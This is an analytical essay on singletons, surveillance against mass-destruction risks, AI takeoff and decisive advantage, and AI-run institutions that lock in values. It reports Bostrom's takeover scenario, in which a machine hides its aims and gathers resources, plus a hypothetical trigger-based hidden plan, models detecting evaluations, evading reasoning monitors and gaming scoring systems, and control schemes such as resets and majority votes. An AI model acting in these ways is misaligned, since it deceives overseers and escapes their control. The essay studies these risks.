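Stopping all invention would avoid black balls, but Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy the world would help less than one might expect. Suppose 10,000 people are willing to use some new weapon, and the number needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 1 and 10,000 (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Halving the group to 5,000 prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, that interval covers about 0.3 of one of the four ranges, so the chance is about 7.5 per cent. Bostrom's own rough estimate is a 5 or 10 per cent reduction in risk.

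He concludes that only two changes would give civilization a general ability to survive black balls. The first, which deals mainly with Type-1 vulnerabilities, is preventive policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The second is global governance strong enough to make states keep the peace, limit their emissions and police their own citizens. A world may need both, because a single country that refused to monitor its people would endanger everyone if one germ could kill billions.

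Policing alone could make states more dangerous. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations.

Neither change directly remedies Type-0 vulnerabilities. Bostrom defines these as cases in which the main actors would go ahead even if perfectly coordinated, because they have underestimated the danger. A singleton could make that mistake as easily as anyone else.

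The authority Bostrom describes needs very few shared values. It has to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes, and it can leave other questions to its member states. A strong treaty organisation might be enough, or a single superpower that could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency. His argument therefore doesn't settle whose values the authority would serve once it had this power.

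### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI software interprets the recordings as they come in. It sends anything that looks suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could use such a system.

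He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. The $140 is a hypothetical figure, not an estimate of what the system would cost. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been nearly $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of world output after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries and about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates. Savings on ordinary crime, courts and prisons might pay for some or all of it.

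The cost would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms. If it flagged each person once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, the world would need about 640,000 officers working 2,000 hours a year. If it flagged each person once a day, the world would need 234 million, or one for every 33 people. At $140 per person, that leaves about $4,600 a year per officer to cover both pay and all the equipment.

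Mistakes would also put innocent people in prison. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, that means about 7,700 plotters and 770,000 innocent prisoners. Even keeping to that ratio would require a test that wrongly accuses only one innocent person in 10,000.

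Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears, to avoid these drawbacks, might leave too little time to act. A system like this would take many years to build, while the warning might be only days or even hours. A biology laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to make a weapon with it the next. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

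He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler would only have to switch on. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. He does not say in the paper whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

### Advanced monitoring and forbidden weapons

A world with such a system would be hard to place on a single scale of technological progress. Its cameras and software would be far ahead of today's, but it might forbid research that is legal now. Bostrom would discourage work on using lasers to enrich uranium, for example, because it could make bombs easier to build, and he would speed up protective technologies such as disease monitoring. This policy, which he calls differential technological development, can matter even if people eventually invent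 everything possible, because a defence is most useful if it comes before the weapon.

Caplan's and Orwell's regimes combine progress in surveillance with stagnation in other fields. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, one of the few questions that scientists still study is how to read a person's thoughts against his will. A totalitarian world government might likewise improve its brain scans while letting medicine and farming stagnate. Tokugawa Japan restricted guns without holding back every craft, and a world state could be far more selective because it would have no foreign rivals whose weapons it needed to match.

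There are limits to how selectively such a state could restrict technology. Cheaper ways of making vaccines may also make it easier to produce germs, and software that recognises suspicious movements could help to aim a weapon. The police would also need to know something about the weapons they were looking for. The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 wanted it to study atomic explosives for this reason. Even a regime that forbids its subjects to study a weapon probably has to keep some people who understand it, and they may be among the most dangerous people in the world.

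### Whether defences could do the same work

Vaccines, protective clothing and air filters could reduce the damage from a new disease without anyone watching what people do at home. If every black ball had such a defence, faster research might be safer than policing. Suppose a defence arrives ten years after the weapon, and each year in between carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of surviving the gap is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would be five years, and the chance would rise to about 59 per cent.

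Bostrom supports work on defences but doubts they would always be enough. Some may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop, and attack might keep its advantage even at technological maturity. For instance, he thinks there may be no adequate protection against nuclear weapons. If attack does keep its advantage, faster research would only bring the danger sooner. The five-year calculation also assumes that faster research doesn't raise the yearly risk, but having more new weapons around at once might well raise it.

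Partial measures could help in the meantime. Governments could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. They could also check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. These measures would interfere much less with ordinary life than a camera around everyone's neck, but they only work against dangers that somebody has foreseen. The case for the Panopticon depends on how likely it is that a black ball will have no defence in time and will be so easy to use that controls on laboratories and suppliers can't contain it, and nobody has a good estimate of that likelihood.

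### Who would restrain the state

Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" to guard against abuse. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it kept a frightened government from building one recklessly during a crisis.

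This safeguard would work only as long as the independent bodies stayed independent. In a singleton, every court, newspaper and oversight board would be under the same final authority. A democratic constitution could protect them for a long time, but if one government took them over, their independence might never be restored. Cooperation between the branches of the state would therefore matter a great deal after unification, even though cooperation between sovereign states had ended.

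Oppression could also create some of the people the system was meant to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism drives a significant part of the apocalyptic residual to extremes. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, and near-perfect policing would stop most people whatever their motives, though it would be least reliable against the officials who ran it.

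The two dangers also differ in how long they last. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a disaster from which civilization could recover, whereas Caplan's regime lasts at least a thousand years. Caplan puts the chance of such a regime at 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall and 25 per cent if it falls to one. If those figures are right and the two outcomes are equally bad, unification is worth supporting only if it reduces the risk of devastation by at least about 25 percentage points. If the regime would be twice as bad, the required reduction is about 50 points. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people have often exaggerated such dangers.

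### Knowing which inventions are dangerous

The state would also have to know what to forbid. Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as mostly random and proposing to regulate its products afterwards. He would first map which technologies depend on which others and where the dangerous ones lie. The map wouldn't have to be complete, he argues, just as a good mechanic can find a fault by understanding how a car's parts fit together, without knowing every part in detail. With such a map, governments might be able to prevent dangerous inventions without watching everybody.

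Critics might reply that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. Ćirković answers that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, claimed that nobody would ever know what distant stars are made of. But Comte's error also shows that experts can fail to foresee what science will do, so it gives little reason to trust a map they draw. A map of black balls would also be dangerous, since it would show a terrorist where to look.

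The Panopticon has some advantage here because it wouldn't need a complete list of weapons in advance. Its officers could start looking for a weapon as soon as anyone discovered it, if they learned of the discovery in time. If the weapon could be made with a battery and two sheets of glass, officers would have no reason to suspect someone holding those items before the discovery. Once they knew about the weapon, they would still have to distinguish bomb-makers from people with ordinary uses for the same materials, such as repairing a window.

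Hidden risks would remain the hardest to deal with, and a frightened society would handle them badly. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, since pointing out a coming disaster is close to dissent. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. His regime built an atomic bomb very quickly once he made it the priority, so totalitarian states can be good at tasks their leaders already take seriously. But to prevent an accident like Castle Bravo, someone on the project must be willing to tell those leaders that the calculations may be wrong.

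## A superintelligent system with a decisive lead

In Caplan's scenario, countries merge into a world government over several centuries. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a much faster route, in which one project builds a superintelligent machine well before anyone else. The machine, or whoever controls it, may then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. Using that lead to disable the competing projects would create a singleton.

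Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a stricter test for such an advantage. The leader must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. The United States failed this test during its atomic monopoly because it had no good answer to the Soviet army in Europe.

### How a lead could open up

In Bostrom's explanation, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At first, nearly all of the effort comes from human engineers. If the system becomes good enough at AI research, it eventually contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and this accelerating self-improvement could become an intelligence explosion.

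In one of his illustrative models, a system's capability doubles every 18 months while people do most of the work, and the system gets easier to improve as it grows. The first doubling after the crossover takes only 7.5 months, and within 18 months the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover. If a second project follows exactly the same curve four months behind, the leader is about 1.17 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover, and about 170 times as capable when it has grown a thousandfold.

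The outcome therefore depends on how long a system takes to get from the human level to far above it. Bostrom thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through this "takeoff" at the same time if it lasted hours, days or weeks, but that several probably would if it lasted years or decades. For comparison, he looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which the second country trailed the first by anywhere from one month, for putting a person into space, to 60 months, for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. He thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one, but conceded that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve a system that had just reached the human level.

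### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Six years before the book appeared, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected one project to pull ahead. He thought intelligence depends largely on a few deep insights into how to design a mind, so a small team that found them might build a system able to redesign itself. Humans have improved their tools and institutions for thousands of years but have never been able to redesign their own brains.

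One of his analogies was the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. At that rate, the reaction doubles in strength after about 1,150 rounds. With an average of 0.9994, it halves over the same number of rounds and eventually dies out. On this view, a small improvement could push one project past a threshold while a rival with an almost identical system remained below it.

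Hanson thought that a mind is useful mostly because it contains a great many particular facts, skills and tools. No single project could produce all of these as cheaply as it could buy them from specialists, who would then share in the gains. He also argued that although growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, trade, copying and leaks spread the benefits well beyond the first adopters. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence might bring another jump of this size, with the world economy doubling in weeks or months, but he doubted that one team would capture the benefits.

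The two men could thus agree about how fast the whole world might grow. Their main disagreement was about how far a project can improve by its own efforts alone.

The AI systems built since then fit neither position neatly. They learn from vast quantities of human writing, which resembles the accumulated content Hanson had in mind, but a few general methods work for a very wide range of tasks. They also need enormous computing power, which makes a small independent team an unlikely winner. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 finding that five giant cloud companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Such concentrated ownership also fits poorly with the idea of gains spread across a whole economy.

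### What a four-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every *T* months, a project with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its follower. A four-month lead makes the project twice as capable if capability doubles every four months, and about 400 times as capable if it doubles every two weeks, because four months then contain about 8.7 doublings.

If what doubles is the amount of computation a system can do, a 400-fold lead may give it far less than 400 times the power, because, as Takahashi points out, the computation that many problems require grows exponentially with their size. In a contest where each side has ten options at every step, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much computation, so 400 times as much lets a side look only two to three steps further. This might win most board games, but it would count for less in a real conflict where neither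 side can see most of what is happening. Takahashi concludes that a leader would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be sure of staying ahead.

Physical work also takes time. A faster mind can design an experiment sooner, but it can't make a crop ripen or a chemical reaction finish earlier unless it finds a different method. The same limit applies to new computer hardware, since somebody has to test it in the real world.

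The factor of 400 also compares the leader with only one follower. If there were 1,000 such followers and their abilities added up, together they would be 2.5 times as capable as the leader. Bostrom uses a stricter standard, under which a system has a "superpower" in technological research, for example, only if it substantially exceeds the rest of the world combined.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who makes a more general objection. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a fairly small increase in brainpower over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and brought no such dominance. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, with far more brain but no great control over the mouse's life. The objection shows that power doesn't rise steadily with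 intelligence. But it gives little reassurance, since on Davis's own account a small further increase eventually had a spectacular effect.

Rivals may also be able to block a leader with much less than parity. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that blocking an attempt at domination usually takes less time than carrying one out. For example, the leader might invent a weapon that takes six months to build. A rival four months behind makes the same discovery, sees how to counter it, and needs one month to put the defence in place, so the defence is ready a month before the weapon. If the leader could build the weapon in three months, the rival would be too late. Takahashi allows for this second possibility, in which a lead gained by luck becomes permanent because the others didn't catch up in time.

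### Why an AI might not hold back

A project with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. Bostrom gives several reasons why human organizations tend to hold back, and argues that these reasons apply less to an AI.

People value extra resources less as they get more of them. Hardly anyone would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a state wouldn't risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of ten times as much. An AI, however, could value every additional unit equally. It would then be indifferent to both bets, and would accept either if the odds were slightly better.

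People also obey moral rules, settle for good-enough results, and act as they think their role requires. They know that revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, which discourages them from taking irreversible steps. A superintelligent machine might not follow such rules, and it might foresee the results of a takeover more clearly.

Human conspirators also risk being betrayed by one another, while a single unified AI has no factions that could turn on each other. Bostrom imagines a group of 100 people in which 60 could seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Since nearly everyone risks ending up on the losing side, all of them have reason to respect the existing rules.

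The last restraint is the harm that conquest would cause. A war to preserve the American atomic monopoly would have killed millions. A power with much better technology might be able to disarm every other country without injuring anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons through a brilliant propaganda campaign. Bostrom isn't sure there would be a cogent moral objection to this if the purpose were to set up a fair and representative world government. But it is doubtful that people really consent when hardly any of them could resist the propaganda, and everyone would have to take the leading power's word about its purpose. Conquest that did little harm would also tempt human leaders, so this restraint could fail even if the AI did only what its owners wanted.

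Most of these arguments show only that an AI could lack a human restraint, not that it would. Designers might give a system modest goals or firm prohibitions, and it might keep to them more reliably than any government. The argument about factions also assumes that all the system's parts and copies share its goals. Takahashi notes that signals take time to travel, so a widely spread system can't make every urgent decision in one place. Its distant copies would have to act on their own and would stay united only if their goals were the same.

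A regime staffed by copies of a loyal AI would need much less internal cooperation than any human government. The shoguns had to bargain with their lords, but the copies could do the work of lords, officials and soldiers without the regime having to offer anything in return.

The values in control could be those of the AI's owners or those of the AI itself. The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, was run by a government that answered to about a tenth of the world's adults. A private AI project might answer only to a handful of directors, and if the machine's goals differed from its builders', even the directors might lose control. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the machine becomes better at AI research than its programmers and hides its abilities and aims from them. It quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers, and acts openly only when nobody can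 stop it.

### Could one company, state or small group outgrow everyone else?

*Superintelligence* is mostly about one project quickly pulling ahead. More recent work also considers how an intelligence explosion could concentrate power through the economy and the state.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research as a whole should speed up dramatically, though less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

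MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that human institutions wouldn't speed up along with technological progress. If history had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and a government elected for four years would have faced 40 years' worth of inventions before the next vote. The dangers they list include a takeover by whichever people control superintelligence. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

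Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do practically all human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. An economy with AGI and capable robots could use its output to build more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output, so its growth rate might keep rising. Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. If it did, larger economies could grow faster than smaller ones.

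Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and two economies of 60 and 40 units neither trade nor copy each other. When the larger one has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller one has reached 100, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. When the larger one reaches 6,000, the smaller one is at about 118, and the larger one's share is 98 per cent.

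Trade makes this harder. A country with a quarter of world output couldn't pull away alone, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible for the United States, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, the American share would go from 25 to about 73 per cent. Cutting off trade would also be expensive at first, because no country makes everything its industries need.

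Copying is the more serious obstacle. A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's research, and it can take apart any robot or chip it buys. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to factories in countries such as Germany, where many of the new machines would be built. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own citizens richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

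Such an effort might come from a group of allies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian states, or from a small group that had seized one government. Obedient AI systems could run the administration and much of the economy for the small group, so it would need far less help from officials and businesses. It could then ban the sales that a democracy would struggle to ban.

A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks copying would be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Spies and departing employees work at human speed, so during an intelligence explosion their information might be out of date before anyone could use it. The commenter thinks a head start of years would certainly be enough, and one of months might be, if nobody attacked or blockaded the leader.

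A single company would have a harder task. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. But Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought adds in a later note that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software rapidly improves first. The company would also have to keep its government from intervening the whole time.

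A country might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, its rivals could later copy all its technology and still never catch up.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models when an economic lead grows and when it fades. Two blocs differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their computing hardware. Without feedback between them, these gaps shrink as the follower imitates and invests. But wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. When hardware isn't a constraint, the lead grows if the product of the strengths of these two effects exceeds the product of the rates at which the gaps in quality and use shrink. In one example, both effects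 have a strength of 0.9 and both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the leader pulls away (0.81 > 0.04). In another, the strengths are 0.05 and 0.1 and both rates are 0.25, so the follower catches up (0.005 < 0.0625).

In Sytsma's model, a lead could become overwhelming even without AI that improves itself. He also finds that a follower gains much more by acting early than by acting after the gap has widened. However, he had no historical data for the strength of either link, so he tried every value between 0 and 1. The share of his simulations in which the leader wins is therefore not an estimate of how likely a leader is to win in reality. The model also assumes that developers can keep their systems under control.

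### How closely developers follow one another

At present, no developer keeps the lead for long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year. Since another model overtook it in February 2024, first place has changed 17 times, and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks. These figures include any changes between two models from the same company.

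The leading models' scores are also close. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra set a record in mathematics but did not lead in software engineering, so who is ahead depends on the task.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them at cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag could differ in other fields.

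These figures are evidence for Hanson's view of the present. Ideas spread quickly, several companies can afford to compete, and a lead of a few months hasn't given anyone control over the others. The figures are much weaker evidence about a faster phase, because the same delay would then give the leader a far larger advantage. The table applies the formula for a four-month lead to delays similar to those Epoch AI measured.

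| Delay | Factor if capability doubles every four months | Factor if capability doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.3 | 11 |
| Four months | 2 | about 400 |
| Six and a half months | 3 | about 18,000 |

The delays could also shrink if followers used AI to copy the leader faster, or grow if the leader stopped publishing and selling its best systems, or kept them for its own research. An index of released models would show a lead based on unreleased systems late, if at all. Bostrom adds that a follower who falls far enough behind may no longer be able to use what it learns about the leader's methods, because they depend on equipment and knowledge it doesn't have.

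The size of a lead also depends on whether one compares companies or countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but both are American, and Bostrom expects governments to nationalize projects that look close to a takeoff. The United States could therefore have a large lead even if the two companies often overtake each other. But in a close race, several parties still have something to bargain over before anyone has won.

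### A singleton that can take its time

Until one project gains control, each project's technology matters mainly relative to its rivals'. After that, the controlling project's technology only has to exceed Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold. Above this threshold, a singleton that is patient and understands the risks to its survival could develop any technology it still lacks.

In Bostrom's account, a united and wise humanity could start by improving its education, information technology and collective decision-making. It could put off synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had reviewed its options thoroughly. It could wait because natural dangers are small over the time this would take. Bostrom suggests that people with stone axes passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, though he admits they had no realistic chance of forming a singleton.

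On this view, the starting level of technology has little effect on the final outcome. A typical star shines for about 30 billion years, so a delay of 10,000 years is about one part in three million of that time. The delay would matter much more to the hundreds of generations who lived and died without better medicine.

The claim depends heavily on the singleton being patient. If a singleton valued each year's benefits 1 per cent less than the previous year's, a benefit 1,000 years away would count for about 1/23,000 as much as the same benefit today. Such a singleton would make almost no sacrifices for the distant future. It might rush a dangerous invention to enjoy it sooner, or never begin a project that would take centuries to produce benefits.

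Patience without wisdom can be harmful, because waiting helps a singleton only if it uses the time to become safer. A singleton with a 0.1 per cent risk of destroying itself each year would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. If it used the first centuries to cut the annual risk to one in a million, its chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would be 99 per cent.

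If "wise" includes knowing which inventions are dangerous and when to make them, the claim nearly reduces to the idea that an agent which avoids fatal mistakes will eventually succeed. It still implies that nothing in present technology or in nature makes success impossible. But a singleton would have to find its mistakes without rivals to learn from, and a superintelligent system might be much better at this than a government of people with today's abilities. If so, the starting level of technology matters after all, because it affects how likely the singleton is to be wise.

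A singleton that passed the threshold could choose its later level of technology. If it wanted as many resources as possible, it would probably develop nearly every technology that physics allows. If it wanted to preserve a traditional farming life, it could limit its subjects to ploughs and carts for millions of years, while keeping surveillance to prevent rebellion and rockets to deflect asteroids. It would keep to either course only as long as its goals stayed the same.

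## An institution run by AI to preserve one set of values

Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could avoid this and keep the same goals for millions of years. They make three claims, all of which assume that AGI exists:

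1. People could preserve very detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions of AI systems that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently and faithfully until an outside force stopped them or the values themselves required an end.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

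These claims are about what people could do, and Finnveden and colleagues mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to do it. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its founders couldn't later change. They regard the arguments for preserving values and preventing disruption as solid. They are less sure that the institution would carry out those values faithfully, because although they know of no credible objection to total stability, they can't rule out every source of drift.

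They call the result lock-in. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and is much less so afterwards. Human extinction would be one example. Values become locked in globally when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Change can still be possible, so the definition covers a ruler who could hand over power tomorrow but almost certainly never will. The values needn't be bad, and founders might fix only a ban on certain weapons, or the rule that people decide by voting, and leave everything else open.

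They assume roughly human-level AGI. Superintelligence isn't necessary, and AI well below the human level in some areas might be enough, although developers might need more time after AGI arrives to make the institution stable. The arrangement therefore needs much less capable AI than Bostrom's takeover scenario does, provided that the institution becomes dominant in some other way, such as by agreement among the great powers.

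### Minds as a record of values

A written constitution can't settle every question its drafters failed to foresee. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a dilemma that a new technology creates, and they recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to work out how they would have answered. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, which could be emulations of the founders' brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When an unclear case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of a stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them about the US Constitution.

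Digital error correction would keep the stored minds intact. Suppose the institution keeps three copies of every bit, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and a machine restores the majority value once a year. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage. Repeating each step on different hardware can also make long computations reliable, and the hardware needed per step grows slowly with the length of the computation. A computation of a trillion steps needs only about twice as much hardware per step as one of a million.

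This kind of error correction assumes that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the data on it, however the data was encoded. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the Earth, and eventually in space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

Error correction can guarantee that the stored mind stays identical, but not that the founders gave it the right goals or that a working copy will keep those goals once it starts to learn.

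### Whether anyone could give an AI the right goals

Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve it with enough time, because a dominant institution would face an easier version. It would need to align only human-level systems, and it could forbid competing AI, which would let it use very slow and expensive methods. Small discrepancies might not matter much, since a system meant to prevent the use of terrible weapons doesn't have to treat every borderline case as the institution's founders would. If the problem proved too hard, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would end up in control, rather than that ordinary human politics would continue.

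Much of the confidence that such an institution could preserve its values rests on testing. The institution would put copies of an AI system into simulated crises and watch what they did. A disloyal system might behave well whenever it recognized a test, but the testers would normally be at least as capable as the system, so they would notice any clue that could reveal the test.

Current AI systems can recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the company's use of fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges each generation of its models is better than the last at detecting evaluations. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models did worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar real use, by 10 to 37 percentage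 points. The models succeeded in 61 per cent of the attempts in which they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 23 per cent of those in which they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The researchers could match the two settings only approximately, but the result suggests that a test can make a system look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

Developers can greatly reduce particular faults. The start-up Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the assigned task. The rates were 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors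 that read its written reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes this to mean that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters.

These results come from companies competing to release products, so they are weak evidence about what a patient institution could achieve in a century. But they do cast doubt on the argument about testers. A tester may see exactly why a simulation looks artificial and still be unable to build a better one.

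Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that plans to misbehave only if it sees the two prime factors of a particular huge number. The system could check the factors instantly by multiplying them, but working them out from the number can be practically impossible, so no tester could produce them in advance. The institution would have to supervise any system that met such an unprecedented input, or find the plan by reading the system's internal computations. The researchers think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could eventually develop highly transparent AGI. If they are wrong, the institution would be relying on tests that a disloyal system might pass.

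### Resets, supervisors and majority votes

Even a loyal system might change as it worked. The institution could limit this by frequently resetting systems to an earlier, well-tested state. A system that guards a warehouse could be reset every day, but an AI engineer on a long project has to remember what has already failed. Copies that had spent much less time on the project would therefore supervise the engineer and approve each new design. They might not be able to judge the value of every design, but they could block anything catastrophic.

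The institution could also refer difficult questions about its values to a central group of interpreters. Other systems would only have to predict the interpreters' rulings and ask when unsure, at least where they were close enough to get an answer in time. Like any regime staffed by loyal copies, the institution would have little need to bargain with anyone. It could still let people vote on its policies if its founders had wanted that, but people couldn't force it to hold votes by going on strike.

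Majority votes would deal with drift that is random. Suppose five copies judge the same question, and each has an independent probability *p* = 0.01 of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong if at least three copies are:

P(majority wrong) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ ≈ 0.00000985

The vote reduces the error rate from one decision in 100 to about one in 100,000. An institution that made one important decision a day for a million years would still get about 3,600 wrong. With 21 independent voters, the chance of even one wrong decision in all that time would be less than one in 80 million.

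### When copies make the same mistake

The calculation fails if the copies share a cause of error. Suppose half of each copy's mistakes come from something that misleads all of them at once, such as a flaw in their training or a false report they have all read. The majority is then wrong in at least one decision in 200. Over a million years of daily decisions, that adds up to about 1.8 million mistakes, whether five copies vote or five thousand.

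Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit for a less extreme kind of dependence. In their model, each voter has a hidden score that combines a factor common to all voters with a factor of its own, and the voter errs when its score falls below a threshold. If each voter errs with probability ε and the scores have a correlation of ρ, the error rate of even infinitely many voters can't fall below

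Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*. For an individual error rate of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.5, this floor is about one in 2,000. For a correlation of 0.1, it is about one in ten trillion. A little correlation would therefore do almost no harm to an institution that could afford enough voters.

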